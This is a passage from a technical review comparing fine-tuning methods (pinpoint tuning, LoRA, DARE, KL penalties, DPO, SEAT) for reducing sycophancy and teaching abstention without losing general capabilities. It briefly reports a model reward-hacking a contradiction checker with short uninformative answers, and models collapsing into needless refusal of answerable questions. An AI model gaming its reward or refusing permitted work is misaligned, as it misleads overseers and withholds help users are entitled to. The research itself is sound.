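| Full fine-tuning | 59.12% | 80.00% | 20.09% | 14.63% | 2.44% | 0.0494 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 70.70% | 80.27% | 43.82% | 23.50% | 17.68% | 0.0043 |
| **Llama-2-13B** | 0.08% | 18.89% | 64.24% | 33.89% | 23.17% | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 61.55% | 84.06% | 60.92% | 25.32% | 18.29% | 0.0476 |
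| Pinpoint tuning | 71.92% | 86.72% | 65.33% | 35.48% | 20.73% | 0.0026 |
| **Llama-2-70B** | 0.22% | 23.66% | 56.86% | 49.51% | 37.80% | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 65.49% | 86.12% | 56.03% | 45.26% | 8.93% | 0.0560 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 82.52% | 91.26% | 63.76% | 51.18% | 36.59% | 0.0035 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 4.69% | 63.58% | 65.76% | 42.61% | 29.27% | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 52.46% | 78.45% | 8.21% | 32.45% | 20.12% | 0.1046 |
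| Pinpoint tuning | 69.68% | 84.69% | 66.72% | 43.75% | 35.98% | 0.0008 |

Full fine-tuning lowered every general score in the table, while pinpoint tuning left most of them nearly unchanged. Llama-2-13B's 8.57-point drop on GSM8K after full fine-tuning is nearly five times its standard error, but its 1.59-point gain after pinpoint tuning could easily be chance. MMLU scores barely changed after either kind of training, so testing on MMLU alone would not have shown the difference.

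Some of the drops probably reflect a change in how the models answered. Guessing on yes-or-no questions should score about 50%, so Mistral's 8.21% on StrategyQA suggests it had mostly stopped giving answers the scoring program could recognise. The 8.93% on HumanEval may be a misprint, because no whole number of correct answers out of 164 gives that percentage.

Full fine-tuning also did more harm on the sycophancy questions than the table shows. Before any challenge, the starting Llama-2-13B model answered 48.96% of them correctly, compared with 34.27% for the fully tuned model. Although the fully tuned model kept a high share of its correct answers when challenged, it had fewer to begin with. Its accuracy after the challenge was 32.12%, barely above the starting model's 30.34%. The pinpoint-tuned model scored 46.99% before the challenge and 47.55% after it.

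Chen and colleagues trained the pinpoint models for 240 steps in most cases and the fully tuned models for 120, and for Llama-2 they also list a higher peak learning rate for pinpoint tuning. The extra training may explain some of pinpoint tuning's advantage on sycophancy, but it cannot easily explain the better general scores, since more training should cause more forgetting.

A more serious gap is that Chen and colleagues did not include a replay baseline. They trained only on the challenge conversations, whereas Wei and colleagues mixed ordinary instruction data into their training against sycophancy. Full fine-tuning with some ordinary data might have avoided much of the damage.

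A lower learning rate might have done so too. Chen and colleagues also tested three Qwen models, and full fine-tuning hardly harmed their mathematics.

| Model | GSM8K before | After full fine-tuning | After pinpoint tuning | Kept answer, full | Kept answer, pinpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 50.80% | 50.04% | 49.28% | 81.64% | 80.69% |
| Qwen-14B | 61.03% | 60.88% | 59.67% | 81.32% | 86.46% |
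| Qwen-72B | 76.04% | 76.19% | 75.82% | 89.09% | 89.58% |

They suggest that Qwen's earlier training made it more robust. But they also fully fine-tuned the two smaller Qwen models at a tenth of the learning rate they used for Llama-2, and Qwen-72B at a fifth, so it is unclear from the results whether the earlier training or the lower learning rates protected Qwen. In either case, Qwen had no loss of general capabilities for pinpoint tuning to prevent.

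### What LoRA and DARE reveal about pinpoint tuning

Pinpoint tuning requires a search for the right attention heads, so developers need to know whether it works better than an ordinary adapter. Using Llama-2-13B, Chen and colleagues compared it with rank-16 LoRA and with DARE, a method that discards most of the weight changes after full fine-tuning.

| Method | GSM8K | StrategyQA | Kept answer | Did not apologise |
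|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.89% | 64.24% | 18.89% | 0.08% |
| Full fine-tuning | 25.32% | 60.92% | 84.06% | 61.55% |
| DARE | 26.91% | 60.96% | 84.34% | 60.38% |
| Pinpoint tuning | 35.48% | 65.33% | 86.72% | 71.92% |
| LoRA | 37.91% | 65.98% | 79.66% | 70.04% |
| LoRA on the selected heads | 36.92% | 66.72% | 86.21% | 86.33% |

LoRA preserved general ability as well as pinpoint tuning did, without requiring a search for which heads to tune. It was more sycophantic, keeping 7 points fewer of its correct answers when challenged. Applying LoRA only to the selected heads closed most of that gap and produced the fewest apologies of any method. For a developer mainly concerned about capability loss, this experiment gives no reason to prefer pinpoint tuning over LoRA.

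Tests with DARE show that changing few weights is not enough to preserve general capabilities. Chen and colleagues randomly dropped 98.71% of the changes from full fine-tuning, which left about as many altered weights as pinpoint tuning had. DARE then multiplies the surviving changes by 1/(1 − 0.9871), or about 78, so a change δ becomes 78δ with probability 0.0129 and zero otherwise. Its expected value is still δ, so it is not surprising that DARE kept both the benefits and the damage of full fine-tuning. *SEAT* (2025) uses a different procedure, sparse updating during training.

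Training randomly chosen attention heads produced much of the improvement seen with pinpoint tuning, so the choice of heads mattered less than the method's name implies. When Chen and colleagues trained 64 random heads in Llama-2-13B, in five runs, the models kept an average of 74.05% of their correct answers when challenged, up from 18.89%. Training the selected heads instead raised this by a further 12.7 points. Average accuracy after the challenge was 45.90% with random heads, with a standard deviation of 1.44 points, and 47.55% with the selected heads. The models with random heads weren't tested on mathematics or code, so it isn't known whether the selection also helped to protect those abilities.

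Training other components as well did some harm. When Chen and colleagues trained the most influential feedforward block (a part of the model that processes each token separately) along with the 64 heads, accuracy before the challenge fell from 46.99% to 43.58%. Other research links these blocks to stored facts, which is partly why the researchers otherwise left them frozen.

Tuning even selected heads can affect more than one behaviour. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues tuned 64 heads they had identified as important for mathematics. GSM8K accuracy rose from 33.89% to 43.52%, and the share of correct answers for which the model did not apologise also rose, from 0.08% to 20.07%. This side effect was welcome, but tuning selected heads might also have harmful ones.

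The correction also barely carried over to other forms of sycophancy. On survey questions where the user states an opinion, Llama-2-13B agreed with the user about 83% of the time before training and about 81% after either full fine-tuning or pinpoint tuning.

### Pinpoint tuning on newer models

*A Few Bad Neurons* reports a rerun of the method on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using 48 heads. The models' preference for sycophantic answers changed by less than 1.5 points on each of the survey tests, which covered views on language research, politics and philosophy. Chen and colleagues had also found little effect on this kind of test, so the result mostly confirms that the method's benefits are narrow.

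The researchers' own method trains about 3% of the neurons in the feedforward blocks. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it lowered sycophantic answers on the philosophy questions from 90.35% to 50.15% but raised them on the political ones from 50.22% to 79.60%. The researchers warn that it is easy to overtrain a few neurons and cause catastrophic forgetting. They ran no general benchmarks, so their results provide little evidence about capability loss.

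Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) tested selected heads more directly in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. They used path patching to choose 32 of the 576 heads in SmolLM3-3B and trained them with rank-8 LoRA. The training data were 800 true-or-false questions, each presented once with a user's opinion and once without. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same examples with LoRA adapters on all the attention heads.

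Sycophancy was measured as the share of 100 test questions on which the model's answer changed when the user's opinion was added. The test was then repeated with an unfamiliar prompt, which asked the model to give its own answer and to predict what percentage of people would answer "true".

| Prompt and measure | Starting model | Selected heads | All heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompt, sycophancy | 24% | 3% | 1% |
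| Familiar prompt, accuracy without an opinion | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Unfamiliar prompt, sycophancy | 27% | 19% | 2% |
| Unfamiliar prompt, accuracy without an opinion | 91% | 76% | 97% |
| Unfamiliar prompt, accuracy with an opinion | 73% | 61% | 95% |

Both methods nearly eliminated sycophancy with the familiar prompt. With the unfamiliar one, the model with only selected heads tuned lost 15 points of accuracy even when the user gave no opinion, while the model with adapters on all heads improved. The first model gave more wrong answers; formatting errors don't explain the loss, since the scoring program could read all of its responses.

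Poor selection does not seem to explain the result either, because knocking out the selected heads reduced the model's preference for the sycophantic answer to 0.43, compared with 0.59 when 32 random heads were knocked out. Mytsyk and colleagues conclude that the model had learned behaviour tied to one instruction format. The learning rate may have contributed, since they used 0.0001 for the selected heads and half that for all heads. They also ran each training method only once. They did not test general capabilities, so their experiment does not directly contradict Chen and colleagues' results on mathematics and code. But it shows that training very few heads can damage performance even on the training questions when the prompt changes.

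### Does LoRA protect abilities or only learn less?

LoRA's lower forgetting is useful only if the model learns the new task about as well as it does with full fine-tuning, because an adapter could also reduce forgetting by barely changing the model.

Biderman and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with code and mathematics, using both continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text and instruction training on questions with answers. They searched for the best learning rate for each method separately to make the comparison fair. They measured learning with HumanEval for code and GSM8K for mathematics, and forgetting with the average score on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge.

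The table gives each method's best score on the new task and its general score late in training. LoRA has rank 256 except where noted.

| Training | New task, full | New task, LoRA | General score, full | General score, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Code, instructions | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
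| Mathematics, instructions | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning when trained on code, but only slightly less when trained on mathematics. It learned less at lower ranks. After four passes through the code instruction data, it scored 35.8% on HumanEval at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64.

Biderman and colleagues then plotted learning against forgetting at each stage of training to compare models that had learned equally well. For code instructions, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and forgot less. For mathematics instructions, full fine-tuning gave a slightly better trade-off. On raw mathematical text, full fine-tuning reached much higher GSM8K scores with no additional forgetting. They conclude that LoRA seems preferable for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics, and that developers can adjust LoRA's rank to balance learning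 against preservation.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) also compared LoRA and fully tuned models that fitted the new task equally well, and found that on every task the fully tuned model had lost more of its ability to predict pretraining text. But in tests on RoBERTa, a small older language model, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at high learning rates. These LoRA models had developed many "intruder dimensions", which are strong directions in the weight matrices that the starting model lacked.

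Whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning can also depend on the data set. *Least but not Last* (2026) reports one data set on which both methods reached 92.9% accuracy, but LoRA had a higher forgetting score (6.6 against 5.3). On another, LoRA had higher accuracy (90.1% against 87.6%) and a lower forgetting score (0.4 against 2.7).

The adapter's initial values made a larger difference than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. On the first data set, adapters built from middle-ranked components of the original weight matrices reached 93.7% accuracy with a forgetting score of 2.1. OLoRA, which sets the initial values differently, had forgetting scores above 25 in every configuration.

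Adapters can protect general capabilities much more obviously when full fine-tuning ties a model to one format. *Efficient Multimodal Planning Agent for Visual Question-Answering* (2026) describes training vision-language models to decide what outside information a question about an image requires. LoRA and full fine-tuning worked about equally well for this task. Afterwards, the LoRA model could still answer ordinary questions about images, but the fully tuned model could not answer them properly. The researchers suspect that full fine-tuning had tied it too closely to the planning instructions. Abstention training could carry a similar risk because its targets are repetitive.

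LoRA's protection is also incomplete. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), ordinary LoRA improved on its new task but lost substantial performance on earlier ones. The paper's method, LaLoRA, adds a penalty on the adapter, which recovered roughly 4 points of that loss. LaLoRA uses substitute data to estimate which weights matter most for the earlier tasks, and penalizes changes to those weights most heavily. Broader substitute data gave better protection, while a stronger penalty made learning slower or weaker.

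### LoRA in abstention training

Among abstention studies, *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the comparison developers need. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on TimeQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time, such as who was married to an actor in a given year. Some questions have no answer, and the correct response to these is "No Answer". They used both full fine-tuning and rank-32 LoRA, which put adapters on only two attention matrices per layer.

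| Training | Word overlap, easy questions | Word overlap, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.127 | 0.138 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.359 | 0.315 |
| LoRA | 0.321 | 0.246 |

Measured by overlap with the reference answers, LoRA achieved 84% of full fine-tuning's improvement on the easy questions and 61% on the hard ones. A higher rank, or adapters on more matrices, might have narrowed the gap with full fine-tuning.

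The experiment cannot show whether LoRA preserves other abilities better than full fine-tuning at an equal gain in abstention, because full fine-tuning reduced both correct and false abstention. Only 12.4% of the easy training questions were unanswerable. Zhou and colleagues also did not test mathematics or coding. A fair comparison would have to stop training with both methods at the same rates of correct and false abstention before measuring general capabilities.

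In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, even low ranks matched full fine-tuning in chat quality after training on a broad instruction set, so learning to abstain should not require an unusually large adapter. But LoRA may be at a disadvantage when the training targets are short. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at learning to label prompts as safe or unsafe when the targets contained only the verdict. Adding a reason to each verdict raised LoRA's score by 4 points and closed the gap.

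"I don't know" resembles a bare verdict, so abstentions that name the missing information might help LoRA in the same way. But the content of the reasons may not explain all of their benefit, because training with reassigned reasons also reduced needless refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that can look harmful, from 66.0% to 40.7% in one version and 44.3% in another.

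## KL penalties that hold the model near its starting point

LoRA restricts how training can change the weights, but even a small adapter can alter a model's predictions considerably. A KL penalty, which Riemer and colleagues combined with replay, restricts the predictions themselves. The training loss becomes

L_total = L_task + β KL

Here L_task is the ordinary loss on the abstention data, and KL is the divergence between the fine-tuned and starting models' predictions. A larger β keeps the fine-tuned model closer to the starting model on the prompts the developer uses to compute the penalty. These can be the abstention questions or other prompts.

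### What each direction punishes

Let p₀ be the starting model's probabilities and p the fine-tuned model's. KL(p₀‖p) averages over the starting model's responses and becomes very large when the fine-tuned model has almost stopped giving one of them. KL(p‖p₀) averages over the fine-tuned model's responses. It is large when the fine-tuned model often gives a response that used to be very rare, but dropping an old response adds little to it.

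Suppose the starting model p₀ abstains on a question 5% of the time and answers it 95%. If the trained model p abstains 99.9% of the time, KL(p₀‖p) is 6.36 and KL(p‖p₀) is 2.98. At 99.9999% they are 12.93 and 3.00. KL(p₀‖p) grows without limit as abstention approaches 100%, but KL(p‖p₀) can never exceed ln 20, or about 3.00, so it puts a fixed maximum on the penalty for never answering.

Reinforcement learning normally uses KL(p‖p₀) rather than KL(p₀‖p). Researchers disagree about which of these is "forward" and which is "reverse", so it is safer to give the formula.

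### How far a penalty lets abstention rise

In reinforcement learning, training maximises the expected reward minus the penalty. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use this standard objective to reduce hallucinations:

E[r(y)] − β KL(p‖p₀)

Here r(y) is the reward for response y. For a single question, we can find the best possible p exactly. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective, which means that r(y) − β ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) has the same value for every response. Solving for p(y), and requiring the probabilities to sum to 1, gives

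p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Each starting probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β), and Z rescales the results.

Suppose abstaining has a reward of 1, answering has a reward of 0, and the model starts with a 5% probability of abstaining. With β = 0.5, the multiplier for abstention is exp(2) = 7.39, and the new probability is 0.05 × 7.39 / (0.05 × 7.39 + 0.95 × 1) = 28%, so the model still usually answers this question. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(10) = 22,026 and the probability is 99.9%, so the model almost never answers it.

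The starting probability matters too. If the model had initially abstained once in a million responses, β = 0.1 would raise that probability to only 2.2%.

The optimum is different for the other direction. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives it for any case with rewards of 1 and 0. If a₀ is the starting probability of the rewarded behaviour, a penalty of β KL(p₀‖p) gives

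a* = [1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βa₀)] / 2.

Starting from the same 5% abstention rate, training with KL(p₀‖p) raises abstention to 55% with β = 0.5 and 91% with β = 0.1. When the penalty is weak, KL(p₀‖p) therefore preserves far more of the original answering. At β = 0.1, 9% of responses are still answers, compared with 0.1% for KL(p‖p₀).

Developers usually choose much smaller values, from 0.001 to 0.05 according to Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. If abstention consistently earned one point more than answering, the multiplier even at 0.05 would be exp(20), or about 485 million, so the penalty would hardly limit abstention at the optimum. But training usually stops long before the optimum, and a weak penalty can still slow the change.

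### The hidden penalty in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) never computes a KL term, but its loss comes from the same optimum. Rearranging the formula for p* gives the reward that would make a particular model optimal:

r(y) = β ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β ln Z

DPO assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another is σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Both responses answer the same question, so the β ln Z terms cancel. The loss for one pair is then

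−ln σ(β [ln(p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)) − ln(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected))]).

In DPO, the frozen reference copy is p₀, and β plays the same role as before. Suppose the pairs imply that annotators would prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer 99% of the time, which is odds of 99 to 1. To fit this preference, the model has to increase the ratio of its probability of "I don't know" to its probability of the wrong answer by a factor of 99^(1/β) from its value under p₀. That factor is 9,801 with β = 0.5 and about 10²⁰ with β = 0.1, so a smaller β allows a much larger change.

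This hidden penalty is a weak limit on how far the model moves from its starting point. If "I don't know" is the preferred response in every pair, the loss keeps falling as its probability rises relative to the rejected response, so no finite change minimizes the loss. The loss also depends only on the two responses in each pair. If the chosen response falls from 20% to 10% and the rejected one from 20% to 0.1%, the loss improves, even though the model gives the chosen response less often and responses outside the pair more often. Pairs made from trivia questions also don't directly penalize changes to the model's code or essays.

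### The choice of prompts

The choice of prompts for a KL penalty matters as much as the penalty's weight, β. On unanswerable questions, the penalty works against the change the developer wants to make. On requests for a Python function or an email, the developer wants no change, and the penalty protects existing behaviour. Answerable questions of the same type as the unanswerable ones also belong with these protected prompts, because a penalty there discourages false abstention.

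Supervised training shows the conflict exactly. If the target is "I don't know" and the penalty is KL(p₀‖p) on the same example, the lowest total loss comes from a blend of the target and the starting model's predictions:

p = (target + β p₀) / (1 + β)

If the first token of an abstention starts at 5% probability, the blend gives it 91% with β = 0.1 but only 52.5% with β = 1. Increasing β to protect general capabilities would therefore also undo much of the abstention training.

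*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports this conflict in work on emergent misalignment, where narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. A KL penalty computed on the fine-tuning data was quite effective at preventing the wider misalignment, but models trained with it did poorly on a synthetic arithmetic task that required behaviour unlike the starting model's. Mixing in random ordinary instructions did not impede learning, but it protected less well than the penalty and made responses less coherent. The best results came from mixing in ordinary examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did.

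A penalty on the training questions may also fail to protect behaviour on other questions. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the easier TimeQA questions, using reinforcement learning with β = 0.01. The model correctly declined 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable SQuAD questions before training and 11 afterwards. Its needless abstentions on SQuAD also fell, from 1,047 to 4, so it had almost stopped abstaining there. A round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning may have caused some of this change.

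In the 2026 work on plasticity, researchers computed the penalty on separate prompts. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat, and measured how much mathematical performance remained after the second stage. They compared both KL directions with their own method, CoKL, which applies KL(p₀‖p) only to the relative probabilities of correct responses. If a model gives two correct solutions in a ratio of 3 to 1, CoKL penalizes changes to that ratio but does not penalize replacing wrong answers with correct ones.

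Each cell in the table gives a mathematics score, then a chat score. On the mathematics scale, 100 is the model's score before chat training and 0 is its score after chat training without a penalty. The chat scale is reversed, with 0 before training and 100 after training without a penalty.

| Penalty | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖p₀) | 68 / 85 | 26 / 102 | −340 / 78 |
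| KL(p₀‖p) | 71 / 93 | 73 / 98 | 45 / 102 |
| CoKL | 72 / 101 | 75 / 101 | 46 / 104 |

KL(p₀‖p) preserved more mathematical ability than KL(p‖p₀) at every size. The −340 means the model lost more with the penalty than without it, but this scale can exaggerate differences when the loss without a penalty is small. CoKL's advantage over KL(p₀‖p) was mostly in chat. Both methods train on responses from the starting model, so they closely resemble the generated replay described earlier.

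*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) instead removes abstention from the penalty. The model gets a special abstention token, and the penalty compares the trained and starting models' probabilities for everything else, rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model answers "Paris" 60% of the time and "Lyon" 40%, and the trained model abstains 80% of the time, answers "Paris" 12% and "Lyon" 8%. When the trained model does answer, the split is still 60 to 40, so the penalty is zero. Because the penalty doesn't limit how often the model abstains, a fixed reward for abstaining has to control that. The method protects the content of answers but doesn't prevent false abstention.

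An ordinary KL penalty on the training questions does less to protect that content as abstention rises. Che and colleagues show that KL(p‖p₀) is the sum of three parts:

KL = KL(abstention rate) + P(answer) × KL(answers) + P(abstain) × KL(abstentions)

The KL penalty can be split into three parts. The first measures the change in how often the model abstains, and the other two measure changes in what it writes when it answers and when it abstains. If the model answers only 1% of the time, the penalty on its answers has a weight of 0.01, so its answers can change considerably while barely increasing the total penalty.

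### When the penalty cannot stop runaway abstention

This weakness can let a model decline questions that it could easily answer. Che and colleagues studied a scoring rule that gives 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under this rule, answering gains points on average if the chance of being correct exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 82% for λ = 4.5. But training can push a model towards abstaining on everything if answering every training question would lose points on average. The hard questions strengthen a general tendency to abstain, which spreads to easy ones.

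A developer might expect the KL penalty to pull the model back. If q is the probability of answering, q₀ its starting value, and v and v₀ the corresponding log-odds, the pull on the log-odds is

β q(1 − q)(v₀ − v) for KL(p‖p₀), and β(q₀ − q) for KL(p₀‖p).

The factor q(1 − q) approaches zero when the model almost never answers. The table leaves out β and assumes that the model originally answered 95% of the time.

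| Probability of answering | Pull from KL(p‖p₀) | Pull from KL(p₀‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 0.075 | 0.94 |
| 0.01% | 0.0012 | 0.95 |

The learning signal from rewards shrinks by the same factor, because a model that almost never answers produces almost no correct answers to reinforce. A KL(p₀‖p) penalty would still pull the model back toward its starting point, but reinforcement learning rarely uses it.

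Che and colleagues observed the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They restricted the first token to a choice between answering and refusing, and built a training mixture on which answering every question lost points. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from essentially 100% to below 1% within ten training steps, in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control with the same KL penalty, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100%.

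A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and abstained on nearly everything for roughly 6,000 steps. It then recovered, and its median probability of answering eventually returned to 100%. A developer who stopped training before the recovery would have had an almost useless model.

The collapse depends on the mix of questions. With λ = 1, for example, answering every question loses points overall only if the model is right less than half the time. Che and colleagues also did not test free-form abstentions, where the first token doesn't determine whether the model abstains. Their results show that a KL penalty does not remove the need to check for false abstention during training.

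### A penalty in confidence training

A penalty can also protect one part of a response while training changes another. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 and Mistral models to estimate whether an answer was correct, using about 20,000 graded answers and rank-8 LoRA. Each training example showed a question and a proposed answer, and the target was a token for "yes" or "no". The probability of "yes" serves as the model's confidence, and a developer could have the model abstain whenever that probability falls below a threshold.

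They describe their penalty as a KL term, but it is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two:

JSD(p₀, p) = ½ KL(p₀‖m) + ½ KL(p‖m), where m = ½(p₀ + p)

Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same value whichever of the two distributions comes first, and it never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. Kapoor and colleagues chose it because neither direction of KL alone worked well enough. They applied it to the tokens of the answer, not to the verdict on whether the answer was correct, so it did not directly penalize changes in the model's confidence estimates.

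Averaged over six models, the penalty cut calibration error, the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, from 29.9% to 10.8%. It barely changed the models' ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, which scored 70.2% without the penalty and 71.6% with it, where 50% is chance. The penalty therefore mainly made the confidence values more realistic. The comparison did not include mathematics, coding or instruction following, so it offers no direct evidence about capability loss.

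### SEAT and penalties on neighbouring questions

*SEAT* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, first presented in 2025 as *Don't Make It Up* and revised in 2026) tests a more deliberate choice of prompts. Its problem is the reverse of this report's, since it starts with a model that already abstains well and aims to teach it new facts while preserving its ability to abstain.

Ordinary fine-tuning on new facts can destroy a model's tendency to ask for missing information. After fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the details of some fictional contracts, researchers asked it for the delivery address in a contract it had never seen. The starting model had asked for more information, but the fully fine-tuned one invented "953 Aupudl Street". It had apparently learned to answer any question of that form.

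SEAT combines two measures:

1. Choose 80% of the model's weights at random and freeze them. Training changes only the other 20%.
2. Copy each training example and replace its subject with an invented name. On these copies, add a penalty of KL(p₀‖p) to the loss, so that the model responds to unfamiliar names as it did before training.

The loss is L_task + γ L_KL, where γ, like β, weights the KL penalty. The method needs no examples of abstention because it trains the model to stay close to the starting model's predictions on the changed questions.

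Shen and colleagues compared SEAT with full fine-tuning, rank-8 LoRA, replay and elastic weight consolidation (EWC). EWC penalises changes to weights instead of predictions:

L_task + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θ₀ᵢ is its starting value, and Fᵢ estimates how important the weight is to the behaviour being preserved, using the average squared gradient of that behaviour's log-probability. If two weights have importances of 4 and 0.01, the penalty for changing the first is 400 times the penalty for changing the second by the same amount. For very small changes, EWC approximates a KL penalty, but it ignores interactions between weights and becomes less accurate as they move further from their starting values. In this experiment, the researchers estimated importance from questions on which the starting model abstained. For replay, they mixed in questions that the starting model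 had not encountered, paired with abstentions, at a one-to-one ratio.

Each model learned one of three sets of facts: the fictional contracts (PISTOL), biographies of fictional authors (TOFU), or news from the first half of 2025. The researchers then asked them 187 questions about invented things, such as the rules of an imaginary sport. Human judges counted a response as an abstention only if it clearly admitted ignorance and referred to the question. The table shows the share of responses that were abstentions.

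| Method | Llama: PISTOL | Llama: TOFU | Llama: news | Qwen: PISTOL | Qwen: TOFU | Qwen: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA | 0% | 12.7% | 0% | 4.7% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| EWC | 1.6% | 6.8% | 0% | 7.9% | 14.7% | 3.7% |
| Replay | 80.6% | 48.7% | 65.4% | 63.9% | 73.3% | 78.0% |
| SEAT | 95.4% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 100% | 99.4% | 100% |

Every method in the table learned the new facts almost perfectly, with scores of at least 0.98 out of 1. LoRA barely protected abstention, although it often protects general capabilities better than full fine-tuning does. EWC did no better, but its models learned the facts so well that a stronger penalty might have preserved more abstention with an acceptable loss in learning. Replay was the only method that rivaled the KL penalty.

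Models trained with SEAT still answered 99.1% of questions about well-known facts correctly on average, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, so they had not learned to abstain on everything. But these questions are very easy, and a model is more likely to abstain wrongly on facts it only partly knows.

For Llama trained on PISTOL, abstention was 63.0% with the KL penalty alone, 80.6% with frozen weights alone, and 95.4% with both. The choice of frozen weights mattered mainly without the penalty. With freezing alone, choosing the weights most important for abstention raised the rate to 90.5%, but with the penalty, all three ways of choosing weights gave between 94% and 96%. The ablation does not include a KL penalty on prompts with their original names or on ordinary prompts, so it does not show how much the swapped names contributed.

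The general benchmarks compare the starting Llama model with the SEAT model trained on PISTOL.

| Benchmark | Before | After SEAT |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8% | 64.0% |
| GSM8K | 76.3% | 74.3% |
| HellaSwag | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.7% | 56.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 48.0% | 49.4% |
| TriviaQA | 51.0% | 57.6% |

Most scores barely changed, and the two-point drop on GSM8K could be due to chance. But PISTOL has only 400 questions. The comparison also omits the other fine-tuning methods, and full fine-tuning might have preserved these scores equally well, so the results do not show that SEAT's penalty was responsible. The tests did not cover coding or instruction following.

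Abstention fine-tuning could also usefully apply the penalty to close neighbours of the training questions where behaviour should stay the same. Invented names suit SEAT because the starting model already abstains on them, but when a model is learning to abstain, the penalty would need to cover questions it can answer, such as the one about O'Hare in Zhu and colleagues' airport example. This might reduce false abstention, but SEAT's experiments do not test it.

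### How little is known about β

Published comparisons of β in abstention training cover very few values. Zhou and colleagues compared 0.01 with 0.04 while keeping the reward fixed. With 0.01, the model exactly matched the reference answer, which was sometimes "No Answer", on 42.7% of the easy TimeQA questions and 26.7% of the hard ones, compared with 41.6% and 25.4% with 0.04. These differences are small and come from one 1.5-billion-parameter model, tested only on the task it was trained for. Adding exact matches to the reward had a much larger effect than changing β, raising the hard-question score by 9 points.

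Chen, Asai and colleagues found a case where a lower β did harm. They gave a response a reward of 1 if a checking model found no contradiction between it and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" also earned 1 because it contradicts nothing. A model trained with β = 0.001 exploited this reward by writing very short, uninformative responses, and its win rate on AlpacaEval fell. With β = 0.003, the model remained informative.

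The lower value was not too weak for every model, since they used 0.001 for their main run with Qwen3-8B. When the test prompt allowed abstention, that model's share of wrong answers on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. When it had to answer, its accuracy was 20.6%, against 20.2% before training. General benchmarks also held up:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B before | After training |
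|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 54.7 | 53.9 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 87.2 | 85.2 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| HumanEval (code) | 83.5 | 86.1 |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 61.6 | 62.2 |

This is some of the best evidence that a model can learn to abstain without a general loss, but it does not isolate the penalty's effect. The researchers stopped training if any general benchmark dropped by more than 10%, which limited the damage. They also trained on the model's own outputs, which alone may protect general capabilities. Training with a different reward, based on the proportion of supported claims, lowered the AlpacaEval score from 54.7 to 42.2, so this kind of reinforcement learning can still cause substantial losses.

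Outside abstention, results differ on whether the penalty is needed. In *iGRPO* (2026), a paper on reasoning, penalty values from 0 to 0.001 made little difference to the scores, so the researchers dropped the penalty to save computation. The plasticity experiments tested CoKL on the 1.7-billion-parameter model with values of 0.1, 1 and 10. The researchers chose 1 because the lowest value preserved less mathematical ability and the highest limited learning in chat.

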